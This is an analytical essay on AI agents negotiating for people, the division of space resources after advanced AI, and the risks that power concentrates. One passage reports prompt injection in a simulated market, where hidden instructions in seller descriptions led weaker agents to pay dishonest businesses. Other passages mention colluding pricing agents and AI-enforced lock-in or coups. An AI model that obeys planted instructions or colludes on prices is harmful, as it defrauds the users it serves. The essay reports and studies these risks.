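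## AI agents that bargain on people's behalf

People who own something and can trade it on good terms depend less on what a government decides to give them. AI agents could make ordinary people much better at trading by finding partners, negotiating and checking that the other side delivered. If everyone had a capable agent, a tenant could bargain with a property company on roughly equal terms, and thousands of strangers with a shared interest could act together. This is probably the most promising route to widely shared choice, because it could work through millions of private decisions without central planning.

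### Scattered knowledge and divided ownership

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Road to Serfdom*, gave two reasons for leaving an economy in many hands.

Knowledge of what people want and what things cost to make is scattered and constantly changing, so no central office can keep track of it. Prices track it automatically. A builder doesn't need to know why copper has become scarce, only that it now costs more. Hayek compared business owners watching a few prices to an engineer watching a few dials.

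Hayek also argued that divided ownership protects freedom, because nobody has complete power over anyone else as long as many people own the means of production and act independently. He thought a millionaire employer had far less power over him than the lowest official of a state that decided how he could live and work. He also argued that a state that takes over everyone's economic power ends up with much more power than all the private owners had combined.

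AI seems to weaken the argument about knowledge, since a system that could follow every transaction in a country might manage what Soviet planners couldn't. Goldstein and Salib reply that markets both combine information and draw it out of people. AI can help a planner combine information, but much of what matters is tacit. People often can't say what they want until they face real products at real prices, and Hayek went further in 1968, arguing that the information doesn't exist until they choose. Goldstein and Salib add that an ideal market already reaches a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, so even a perfect planner could only match it.

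This reply is more convincing against Soviet planning than against planning with AI. A planner could also offer people choices and watch what they do. An AI agent that knows its user well enough to bargain for her could just as easily report her preferences to a ministry. So the knowledge problem may no longer rule out a planned economy. Goldstein and Salib's point about ideal markets removes one excuse for central control, but a ruler who wants control for its own sake won't care that planning is no more efficient than markets.

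Hayek predicted that parliaments would never agree on a plan for a whole economy, so they would hand the job to experts and end up with an economic dictator. His argument about freedom doesn't depend on how clever the planner is, and good AI planning, if anything, makes it more relevant. Voters might be more willing to hand the job to an AI system that planned well, and whoever could change the system's goals would then have enormous power.

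But the protection Hayek describes depends on people having alternatives. He thought even a badly paid, unskilled worker in England was free because he could change his job or move. After full automation, nobody could escape a bad employer by finding a better one. Someone who had nothing to exchange and lived entirely on payments from one source would be in the position Hayek feared most, where opposing the only employer means "death by slow starvation".

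### Who pays for quiet

The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that when one person's activity harms another, the two can make a deal instead of waiting for a regulator. According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing and it is clear who has which rights, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start.

Suppose a factory gains 100 a year from a noisy process that costs its neighbours 150. Stopping the noise would make them 50 better off in total. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the factory would have to pay them at least 150 for permission to make noise that earns it only 100, so it stays quiet. If the factory has a right to make noise, the neighbours can pay it to stop, and any price between 100 and 150 benefits both sides.

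| | Noise | Factory gains | Neighbours lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours hold the right | stops | 0 | 0 |
| Factory holds the right, no bargaining | continues | 100 | 150 |
| Factory holds the right, deal at 125 | stops | 125 | 125 |

In the last row, bargaining stops the noise and leaves each side 25 better off than without a deal. But the neighbours are still 125 a year worse off than if they had held the right, so easy bargaining makes outcomes efficient without making shares equal.

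In the example, the best possible agent could bring the price down from 150 to 100, saving the neighbours 50. A right to quiet would save them at least 100 more, even without an agent.

Transaction costs explain why such deals are rare. Suppose the neighbours are 100 households that each lose 1.50, and finding, persuading and collecting from each household costs 1. Organising the deal then costs 100, twice what the deal would gain, so the noise continues. If AI agents cut the cost to 0.01 per household, the total falls to 1 and the deal goes ahead.

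A deal to stop the factory's noise won't go ahead if the neighbours are too poor. They might refuse anything less than 150 to put up with the noise, yet have only 60 to spend on stopping it. The noise then continues if the factory holds the right to make it, even when bargaining costs nothing. So for poor people, who holds the right at the start can decide whether they get any quiet, as well as who pays for it.

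### When bargaining costs almost nothing

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, examine what happens if AI agents sharply reduce transaction costs. An agent can collect dozens of quotes at once and start negotiating a summer holiday rental in January, without getting tired or embarrassed. Someone who buys a house once a decade could have an agent that draws on millions of past sales, and companies would find it harder to profit from confusing phone contracts.

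These agents help individuals deal with companies, and they might also make companies smaller. Coase argued in 1937 that transaction costs do much to explain why firms exist. If hiring strangers for each task became as easy as giving orders to staff, a few people with good agents could do what now takes a corporation. Shahidi and colleagues expect large changes in what firms do for themselves and what they buy. But these changes may not favour small firms, because AI also makes large organisations cheaper to run.

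The internet mostly didn't eliminate price differences, although many economists expected it to because shoppers could compare sellers so easily. This is a reason for caution about AI agents. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that sellers facing better-informed buyers may put more effort into hiding the real price. Agents that reveal their users' preferences would also let a company charge each customer close to the most that customer would pay. Such a market could be perfectly efficient but leave buyers with almost none of the gains. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question.

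The most ambitious proposal is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* by Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He imagines agents settling conflicts that now go to councils and regulators. For example, if your child has asthma, your agent tells delivery trucks that it will cost more to use your street. Each truck's agent then decides whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. Ambulances pass for free.

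Agents could shift power most by organising people quickly. Krier describes a factory that wants to increase its emissions, and 10,000 residents who, through their agents, almost instantly agree on a single price for accepting the increase. Large groups whose members each have a little at stake usually lose to small groups with a lot at stake, because organising takes so much time and money. If it took very little of either, people with no political connections would gain a great deal.

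People can still bluff even when organising is easy. A developer who needs every homeowner's consent may face one who demands a fortune. Krier proposes a club in which owners privately state the least they would accept, and software uses these figures to make one offer at the same price for everyone. He says exaggerating would then be pointless because it would risk the deal without raising the payment. That is true for most members, but the owner whose figure sets the price could still gain by exaggerating. If nine owners would accept 10 and the tenth would accept no less than 20, everyone has to get 20, and the tenth can ask for 25 and hope the developer agrees.

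Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim for their property. This would discourage bluffing, but it would burden someone with little money who values her home far above its market price.

Krier doesn't want everything to be for sale, so on matters such as a neighbourhood's character, agents could negotiate with equal weight for each person, whatever their wealth. The state would still run courts and prevent catastrophes. Krier also accepts that somebody has to decide the starting rights, which determine "who ends up richer". He would begin with the rights in existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. That is a reasonable start, but it means a working democracy has to exist before the bargaining can spread power very far.

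### What happened when researchers let agents trade

Researchers have begun to test whether agents can do any of this, and whether people with better models get better deals.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them from Microsoft, built a simulated market for *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes or repairs and extras such as outdoor seating, and gained nothing from an order that missed any requirement. The researchers compared what customers gained with the best possible result.

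When the market showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' gains further, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents were also far too quick to accept an offer. Every model chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a seller would gain more from faster replies than from better food or lower prices.

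More advanced models were generally better at resisting fraud. Some businesses in the simulation invented awards and reviews, or hid instructions to the shopping agent in their descriptions. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest businesses. But a newer or larger model didn't always earn its customer more. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the small open models, beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market.

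The customers in this study were invented, so it can't show whether users would notice a bad agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer because it involved real people and belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded on Slack, the company's messaging system, and the employees couldn't intervene. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later handed over the goods.

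Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for research. In two of the four versions everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Better models did win better terms:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price received when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
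| Price paid when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The average price was about $20, so using the weaker agent cost a person roughly an eighth of the price of a typical item. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller both times. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

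Users hardly noticed the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's after seeing both.

That comparison is too small to show that people can't tell the difference at all. The participants were also volunteers at an AI company, trading ping-pong balls and old snowboards with colleagues, and they might examine a mortgage more closely. But a gap could easily go unnoticed in ordinary life, because someone who sells a bicycle for $38 never finds out that another agent would have sold it for $65.

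Anthropic notes that its results resemble those of a 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues on how a model's size affects its negotiating. It also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's characteristics and the way they instruct their agents do affect outcomes. If so, people would get different deals even if they all used the same model.

### Agents that still bargain badly

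Other experiments suggest that current agents aren't skilled enough to make full use of an advantage. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models negotiated prices with different amounts of leverage, from sources such as a good alternative offer or plenty of time, and most ignored it. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. Only GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, held firmer when it was strong.

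In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information quickly and accurately, but it didn't reliably get them better terms. The opening offers largely determined the final deals. Making agents state what they wanted in return for each concession made their bargaining look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

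For now, this clumsiness probably protects ordinary people, because a company that knows a lot about a customer can't rely on its agent to use that knowledge to get a higher price. This accidental protection will disappear if agents become able to do so reliably.

The newest of these experiments, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), looked at bargaining between firms in a supply chain when some of the information is private. It compared AI agents with ideally rational negotiators:

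| | AI agents | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds needed | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share left after counting the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The agents nearly always reached a deal, so AI bargaining clearly works well enough to be useful, but the two firms still lost about a third of the possible gains to haggling. Delay often matters to users, even if it may not affect their agents. Results differed between model tiers. However, they reflect only the firms' combined gains, so they don't show whether a better agent wins at the other side's expense, and no human users took part.

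### Good agents for everyone

Krier expects good agents to become cheap enough for everyone, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours. In the meantime, he proposes "agent vouchers" that would buy a basic agent for people who can't afford one, much as the state provides public defenders.

The phone comparison holds for tasks where an agent only has to be good enough. A cheap agent that finds a doctor or cancels a subscription is no less useful because someone else has a better one. In a negotiation, though, an agent's usefulness depends on how it compares with the one on the other side. Court cases are similar, since the right to a public defender guarantees a lawyer but not one as good as a rich client can hire.

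Shahidi and colleagues think providers will have trouble charging much for agents because software is so cheap to copy, unless agents do better with more computing power. The price could then rise with the stakes, and a company arguing over a billion-dollar contract would spend far more on its agent than a tenant could. They expect the benefit of extra computing power to shrink eventually, and if it shrinks fast enough, a modest voucher would buy an agent nearly as good as the richest company's. The best models usually reach the public after some delay, so ordinary people's agents are already fairly close to the best. Still, a gap of an eighth of the price on every deal would add up if the same people always had the weaker agent.

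### Whose side the agent is on

A capable AI agent helps a person only if it works for that person. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, imagines AI agents as "our faithful representatives". Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent that people might actually get. A bring-your-own agent belongs to the user and carries her preferences from site to site. She borrows a "bowling-shoe" agent from the shop or platform where she is trading. It is convenient and often works better on that site, but it may steer her towards whatever is most profitable for the platform.

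Krier thinks that if users can switch easily, competition will solve this problem because they will soon spot and abandon agents that don't serve them. Project Deal is evidence against that, since people whose agents got them worse prices were about as satisfied as everyone else, and competition can't eliminate a fault that customers don't see. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* similarly describes a customer who is happy with the price her agent found but can't tell whether it was the best offer available or whether the agent had a reason to promote sponsored products.

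Switching agents may not stay easy either. An agent that has spent ten years learning someone's tastes is hard to replace, unless the law lets the user transfer everything it has learned to a competitor.

Independent testing would help more than relying on users to check their own agents. A consumer group could send 1,000 identical requests to each agent and publish the prices each one got, which would reveal differences that no single customer could see. Providers would tune their agents to the tests, as they do with benchmarks, but secret shoppers using real accounts would be harder to fool.

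### Coalitions and cartels

Easier bargaining lets sellers form a cartel, just as it lets 10,000 residents form a coalition. Suppose three suppliers can each make something for 60 that customers value at 100. If they compete, the price falls towards 60 and customers keep most of the gain of 40. If their agents agree to charge 100, customers still buy but gain nothing. The outcome is just as efficient because the same number of goods are sold.

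Cartels have trouble reaching agreements and catching members who cheat, and AI agents could make both easier. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paired AI agents colluded. If most sellers in a market use the same company's model, they might settle on the same high price without communicating, which would be harder to prosecute than a secret meeting.

Buyers' agents could organise in response and refuse to pay more than 60. The two blocs would then have to split the gain. Buyers would do better than if they faced a cartel alone, but the bargaining would be between two blocs rather than many independent people. The companies that supplied each side's agents would have a lot of influence over the result.

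### Who runs the marketplace

Agents also need a platform to bargain on, and its owner can take a share of the gains. Suppose the neighbours and the noisy factory can bargain only through one platform, and their deal creates a gain of 50. The platform could charge the neighbours 149, pass 101 to the factory and keep 48. Both sides would accept, because each would be 1 better off than with no deal. The platform would get nearly all the benefit of easier bargaining. If the neighbours held a right to quiet, they wouldn't need a deal and the platform would get nothing.

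A platform also has the less obvious power to decide which businesses an agent sees and whose message arrives first. If agents keep choosing the first proposal most of the time, whoever controls the order of messages largely decides who makes the sale. Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Later models may compare offers more carefully, but they can only compare the offers the platform shows them.

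The obvious defence is for agents to deal with each other directly, or to move between rival platforms. For example, Shahidi and colleagues describe a shopper's agent that bypasses Walmart by contacting a seller's agent. Platforms are already resisting outside agents with lawsuits, stricter terms of service and files that list what automated visitors may access. Their complaint is fair, because outside agents use listings and data that the platforms paid to collect. But a platform that can exclude every agent except its own can make its customers use an agent that works for the platform. Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to require interoperability, so that people can use the same agent everywhere. They leave open whether outside agents should have to pay for access.

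Concentration among agent suppliers could matter even more than concentration among platforms. Shahidi and colleagues say the agent business will probably be as concentrated as the AI industry if successful providers have to build their own foundation models, the large general models that agents run on. Millions of people could then bargain with each other through agents from three or four companies. Each person might get good terms, and the market would look decentralised, but a change at one company could alter how a whole country negotiates.

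### Deals with someone who can break them

Every deal described so far relies on a court to enforce it. Krier accepts that no court can enforce a bargain with the state itself. A government can sell residents a right to quiet this year and cancel it next year. Krier calls this lack of enforcement the "political Coase theorem" problem, and elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model face it too.

Krier answers that if agents record all prices and payments in public, everyone can see when a ruler takes something without paying, and that AI could also audit public spending and look for signs of corruption. Both would make cheating riskier for a government that has to win elections or keep its officials' loyalty. They would do much less to restrain a ruler with an obedient automated army, who could let people keep trading and still take what he wanted.

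## Dividing space and trading across different values

Almost all the resources anyone could ever own are beyond Earth, and nobody owns them yet. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and it is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. If advanced AI makes these resources usable, today's fortunes will be tiny by comparison, and whoever divides up space will largely decide how wealth is distributed.

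In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company grabs resources first holds them indefinitely. Within the solar system, a country or company with a temporary lead could gather enough energy and material to outgrow everyone else without fighting. Nearly all resources lie beyond the solar system, so early decisions about who owns them could shape almost everything that follows.

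### Reaching a star first and keeping it

A company that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have about 1,000 times as much energy as all the sunlight falling on Earth. Rivals who stayed on the ground couldn't match that. But they would probably see the company building its collectors, and some government's police or missiles could reach its launch sites.

A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long-term future* doubts that one actor could dominate the solar system permanently, because sending power and data between planets is hard and radiation constantly damages equipment. These sound like problems that very advanced AI could solve. The company's dependence on Earth in the early years seems a better reason for doubt.

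Further out, a first claim lasts only if a star system is easier to defend than to conquer, which MacAskill calls defence-dominance in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new weapons. He thinks widespread settlement of space could plausibly make the defenders' advantage permanent, if it still holds once there are no important technologies left to invent. It might hold partly because an attacker would have to carry everything across light years to fight a defender with a whole star's energy. However, an attacker might need much less to destroy a star system than to take it over.

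Leaving first also doesn't guarantee arriving first. Suppose one fleet travels at 99% of the speed of light and a rival leaves ten years later at 99.9%. The rival overtakes it about 1,100 light years from home. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so the first fleet would reach the nearby stars first and the rival would reach most of the others first. But if the first fleet travelled at 99.9999% of the speed of light, no fleet that left ten years later could overtake it within 10 million light years. A short head start therefore matters much more when ships travel extremely close to the speed of light.

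MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. But someone who captured a millionth of the Sun's output would need more than a century to collect one hour's worth. Whoever controls most of the solar system's energy would therefore have a large advantage in settling other star systems. A smaller actor could still send a few probes and have them build more when they arrived.

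### What the law allows

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as their territory, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. It doesn't clearly settle whether a company may own what it digs up. A 2015 American law lets American citizens and companies own and sell resources they extract, without claiming the place they came from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. MacAskill calls the American position very permissive, and says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

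The distinction between a place and what someone takes from it works well for a few tonnes of ice. It means much less if a company can take apart a whole asteroid or surround a star with solar collectors, leaving nothing useful for anyone else. The treaty also lets any country withdraw on a year's notice, and no court on Earth could remove a settlement from another star.

*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests working towards a shared international understanding that the treaty makes such grabs clearly illegal. MacAskill proposes adding a clause to new space laws that would make claims beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. He thinks this might meet little resistance, because the people involved don't expect rapid expansion into space soon. Other limits could take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached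 1% of Earth's.

He expects widespread settlement to come perhaps only a few years after people realise it is near. It would help to agree on rules before then, while several countries still think they might lose the race, because a country that is clearly ahead has much less reason to sign.

A legal division could still be very unequal. If governments auctioned star systems, the richest bidders at the time could turn their wealth into permanent ownership. By contrast, dividing the Milky Way equally among everyone alive today would give each person at least a dozen stars. Dividing just 1% of it equally would still give each person about an eighth of a star's output, which is more than 100 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Ordinary people could therefore be extraordinarily rich with a small share of space, provided they got one and could keep it.

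### Whether trade would undo a first grab

Goldstein and Salib reply that an early lead in ownership need not last. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can make the most valuable use of them. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent a substitute, and owning it doesn't stop others from finding better ways to use it. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

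They conclude that clear, medium-sized private claims work best, even if they go to whoever seizes them first. When everybody owns a resource together, nobody has much reason to develop it, and when ownership is split into tiny pieces, a single holdout can block a project. This is a reasonable case for private property in space, but it gives little support to letting one company claim a thousand galaxies, because medium-sized claims require either many claimants or a limit on how much each can take.

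Much of what weakened Standard Oil's hold on its market would also be missing in space. Oil has substitutes, and prospectors kept finding new fields that the company didn't control. Someone who owned all the platinum in the asteroids would face similar competition. But nothing can replace energy and matter in general, and once every reachable galaxy has an owner, there is no unclaimed supply left to find.

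The American government could break up Standard Oil because Rockefeller could not defend his refineries against it. If a star system is so easy to defend that its first owner can keep it against any rival, the owner can also defy a court that orders its holdings broken up. Governments could then enforce antitrust law only by acting before the owners left.

Unlike Rockefeller, owners in space might also never die. MacAskill points out that digital minds don't age and that medicine might stop people from ageing, so the same owners, with the same values, could hold power indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib see an advantage in this, since someone who expects to live for thousands of years has selfish reasons to care about the distant future. But such an owner can also wait a very long time for a good price. The expansion of the universe puts more of it permanently out of reach each year, which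 is a reason to use or sell a claim soon, but not a reason to accept a low price.

Sellers also keep the money from the sale, so bargaining can put a resource to its best use without making wealth more equal, as with the noisy factory. Rockefeller became richer after the break-up of Standard Oil because he kept his shares in the companies that replaced it. Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore more persuasive about who will use space than about who will be rich.

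### Buying most of the universe with 1% of it

Someone with a small share can gain a lot by trading if they want different things from everyone else. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) starts with two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch, so both gain from swapping. People with different moral views can similarly gain from an exchange that each thinks better satisfies their own moral view.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

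Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same idea to galaxies. Suppose most people have fairly ordinary values, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible across the whole universe. The first group could turn the Milky Way into its idea of a utopia, and the second could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards, perhaps even if the utilitarians began as a much smaller minority.

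How much the minority can get by trading depends on how much the majority cares about distant galaxies. Suppose there are a million galaxies of equal size, and the majority starts with 99% of each and the minority with 1%. The minority values all galaxies equally, so it offers its 1% of the Milky Way for as much of the other galaxies as it can get. If the whole Milky Way is worth 100 to the majority, that 1% is worth 1 to it.

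| What all the other galaxies together are worth to the majority | Most of them that the minority could end up with |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 100 for each galaxy | 1% |

In the first row, the minority could trade about half of its share of the Milky Way for everything outside the Milky Way. In the last row, the majority cares about distant galaxies as much as its own galaxy, so the minority can gain almost nothing by trading.

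These are the best prices the minority could hope for. A single owner of the 99% could demand everything the minority had in the Milky Way, even if he would have accepted half. With thousands of independent owners, competition to sell would lower the price. So small holders benefit most from trade when the large holdings are split among different owners.

Differences over location are only one reason to trade. Some people will want resources soon, while others are willing to wait. Some may want rocky planets to live on, and others beautiful regions to preserve. Someone who doesn't mind risk could buy a claim to a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled. AI agents could find and negotiate such deals at very little cost.

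### When both sides want as much as possible

Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about trade between people who value resources linearly, meaning that twice as much is always twice as good. If neither side cares where the resources are or when it gets them, any galaxy one side gains is an equal loss to the other, so someone who starts with 1% of the resources ends with about 1%.

Great wealth might make such wants more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people satisfy their wants for comfort first, so very rich people are left wanting things they can never get enough of. These could include helping others, but also more years of bliss, copies of themselves, or shrines in their honour. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires together give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence about people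 a billion times richer, but it doesn't suggest that wealth reliably makes people generous.

The people who end up with the most are also unlikely to be typical. Trammell and Patel expect the families that save the most to own nearly everything, and the people who claim distant galaxies will probably be those who want them most. So the holder of 99% may be much harder to satisfy than the average person. This seems to be the biggest problem with the hope that small holders could buy most of the universe cheaply. Such a bargain seems more likely if most of the resources start out with ordinary people, who would mostly be content with a small part of the Milky Way.

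Goldstein and Salib object that trade can increase the total available, even between people who want everything. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Together they would reach more galaxies before these moved too far away, and get more use from each.

Suppose a small holder with 1 unit of resources invents a way to get 10% more out of everything. The large holder could trade 9 of its 99 units for the invention and get as much from the remaining 90 as it previously got from 99. The small holder could therefore end up with up to 10% of all resources.

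But the large holder would pay that much only if it couldn't make the same discovery itself, and it has 99 times as many resources for research. If it could catch up in a few years, it would pay only to avoid the delay. Once there was nothing left to invent, small holders could no longer earn anything this way. Goldstein and Salib are right that a 1% share needn't stay at 1%. It could grow a lot if small holders kept making discoveries that large ones couldn't, but AI good enough to settle galaxies would probably make that rare.

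Two sides can also gain if the same resources can serve both. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society of beings who have both. Suppose a shared project gives each side 90% of the value it would get from using the same resources in its own favourite way. If the small holder put in its 1 unit and the large holder put in 9, the project would be worth 9 units to each. The large holder would be no worse off, and the small holder would have nine times as much value as before. If the shared project gave each side only 50%, neither could gain without the other losing.

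Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people with unlimited wants could find such a project, because each view probably has a very specific best use of resources. People who seem alike may even have less to offer each other than people who differ. Two believers who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, would each do better trading with an environmentalist than with each other.

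### Bargaining before anyone has won

Rivals may have better reasons to share before they know who will win. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values may all expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight.

Suppose one side has an 80% chance of taking everything, and fighting would destroy a tenth of the resources. If both sides want as much as possible, fighting is worth 72% of the original total to the stronger side and 18% to the weaker one. Both would prefer any deal that gave the stronger side between 72% and 82% to fighting. A side that would be almost completely satisfied with a small share has an even stronger reason to accept a guaranteed share. Once one side has won, it may have no reason to offer the other anything.

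Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that it is usually sensible to delay long-lasting agreements until people know more, but that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out.

A deal between two great powers would prevent one of them from taking everything, but it might leave everyone else with nothing. Private deals between ordinary people could concentrate wealth in another way. If people repeatedly staked everything they had on even bets about the future, about one person in a thousand would hold all their wealth after ten rounds. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* therefore suggests capping the fraction of future resources that anyone can stake and requiring people to show that they understand the terms. Both measures seem wise, especially if people who lose their wealth can't earn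 it back by working.

### Few traders, bans and threats

All these bargains require people to have something to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that if only a few people hold power, the most valuable moral views may not be among theirs. Trade would also do little to spread power in that case. A 1% share is enough to bargain with, but people with nothing would depend on others' generosity, however small a sacrifice it would be to give them galaxies.

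Even if power is widely spread, a majority could ban things that only a minority values. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who cared only about pleasure might think these laws forbid some of the best things money can buy. Spreading votes widely therefore doesn't guarantee widely shared choice unless there are limits on what a majority can forbid. Goldstein and Salib imagine a federation of planets in which the agreements that cover the most territory impose the fewest rules. That would allow very different ways of life, though someone would still have to enforce the rules.

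Threats are a harder problem. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. In a fair trade, Alice might accept resources from Bob in return for treating her animals better. But she could also threaten to mistreat many more animals than she otherwise would unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would be better off if Alice had never existed. On moral views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, threats could destroy most of the future's value even if carrying them out took only a small fraction of resources.

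Threats could also concentrate ownership without anyone carrying them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion. Secure borders wouldn't protect them, because the threatener can do the harm inside their own territory, and if that territory is easy to defend, the victim can't stop them. People who could convincingly commit to never giving in would give others less reason to threaten them, but some threats might be too terrible to ignore.

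An authority that could inspect every star system might prevent threats, but it would hold enormous power over everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They say they haven't studied the problem closely. There is little public writing on it, partly because spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

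### When an early division becomes final

Large fortunes and empires on Earth have usually broken up eventually. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could change this. By their definition, something becomes locked in when its long-run future suddenly becomes much less uncertain. It can still change afterwards, but only within a much narrower range.

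MacAskill describes how this could work. A dominant power writes a constitution, which might list who owns which galaxies. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and builds all military and police AI to obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so no accident can destroy them all. Whenever newer systems might have drifted from their original goals, it reloads an old copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

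Power that is secure only briefly could also become permanent. A government that is safe for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. Ten steps would keep it in power for about 10,000 years. But if each step had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be about 35%. For power to last indefinitely, the chance of failure at each step would have to keep shrinking. MacAskill thinks it could shrink as the government learned to predict and prevent more of what might go wrong.

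Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a dominant institution, and Goldstein and Salib object that none has ever existed. Goldstein and Salib also question whether rival groups would choose a permanent deal enforced by AI, since these groups already have contracts, elections and laws of varying strength. They might choose one because weaker promises often fail when power is shifting quickly. A country that expects its rival to be ten times stronger next year may accept only a promise the rival can never break.

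The objection gives good reason to doubt that one set of values will rule everywhere, but less reason to doubt a permanent division among several owners. MacAskill points out that individual countries could lock in their own institutions, and that two countries could enforce a treaty by building all their military and police AI to obey it. If defence is much easier than attack, the division can last without any owner dominating the others.

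Space could be divided permanently and still be widely owned. If billions of people had secure claims when settlement began, they could protect their stars with the same technology a trillionaire would use to protect galaxies. Easy defence and long lives would make early ownership last, whether it was equal or unequal, so the outcome would depend mostly on how many people had enforceable claims before the first ships left. Without new rules, the first claimants would probably be a few governments and companies, because they would have the energy and the rockets.

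MacAskill also suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. The first international agreements on communications satellites were temporary, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates could let people correct a bad division of the solar system, as long as governments could still enforce a new one, but they wouldn't bring back ships already on their way to other galaxies.

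## Published estimates of how likely concentration is

Few people have estimated the probability of any of these possibilities, and the existing estimates are of different outcomes. A 10% chance that one person seizes the American government is a very different estimate from a 10% chance that a few people end up controlling most of the galaxy.

### A coup in the United States

Tom Davidson gives the clearest estimate for a coup. In a July 2025 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, he puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at "10% or something", and says he is thinking about the United States. He would put the risk of a coup at around 2% based on existing political trends alone, ignoring AI. The same transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom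 Davidson*.

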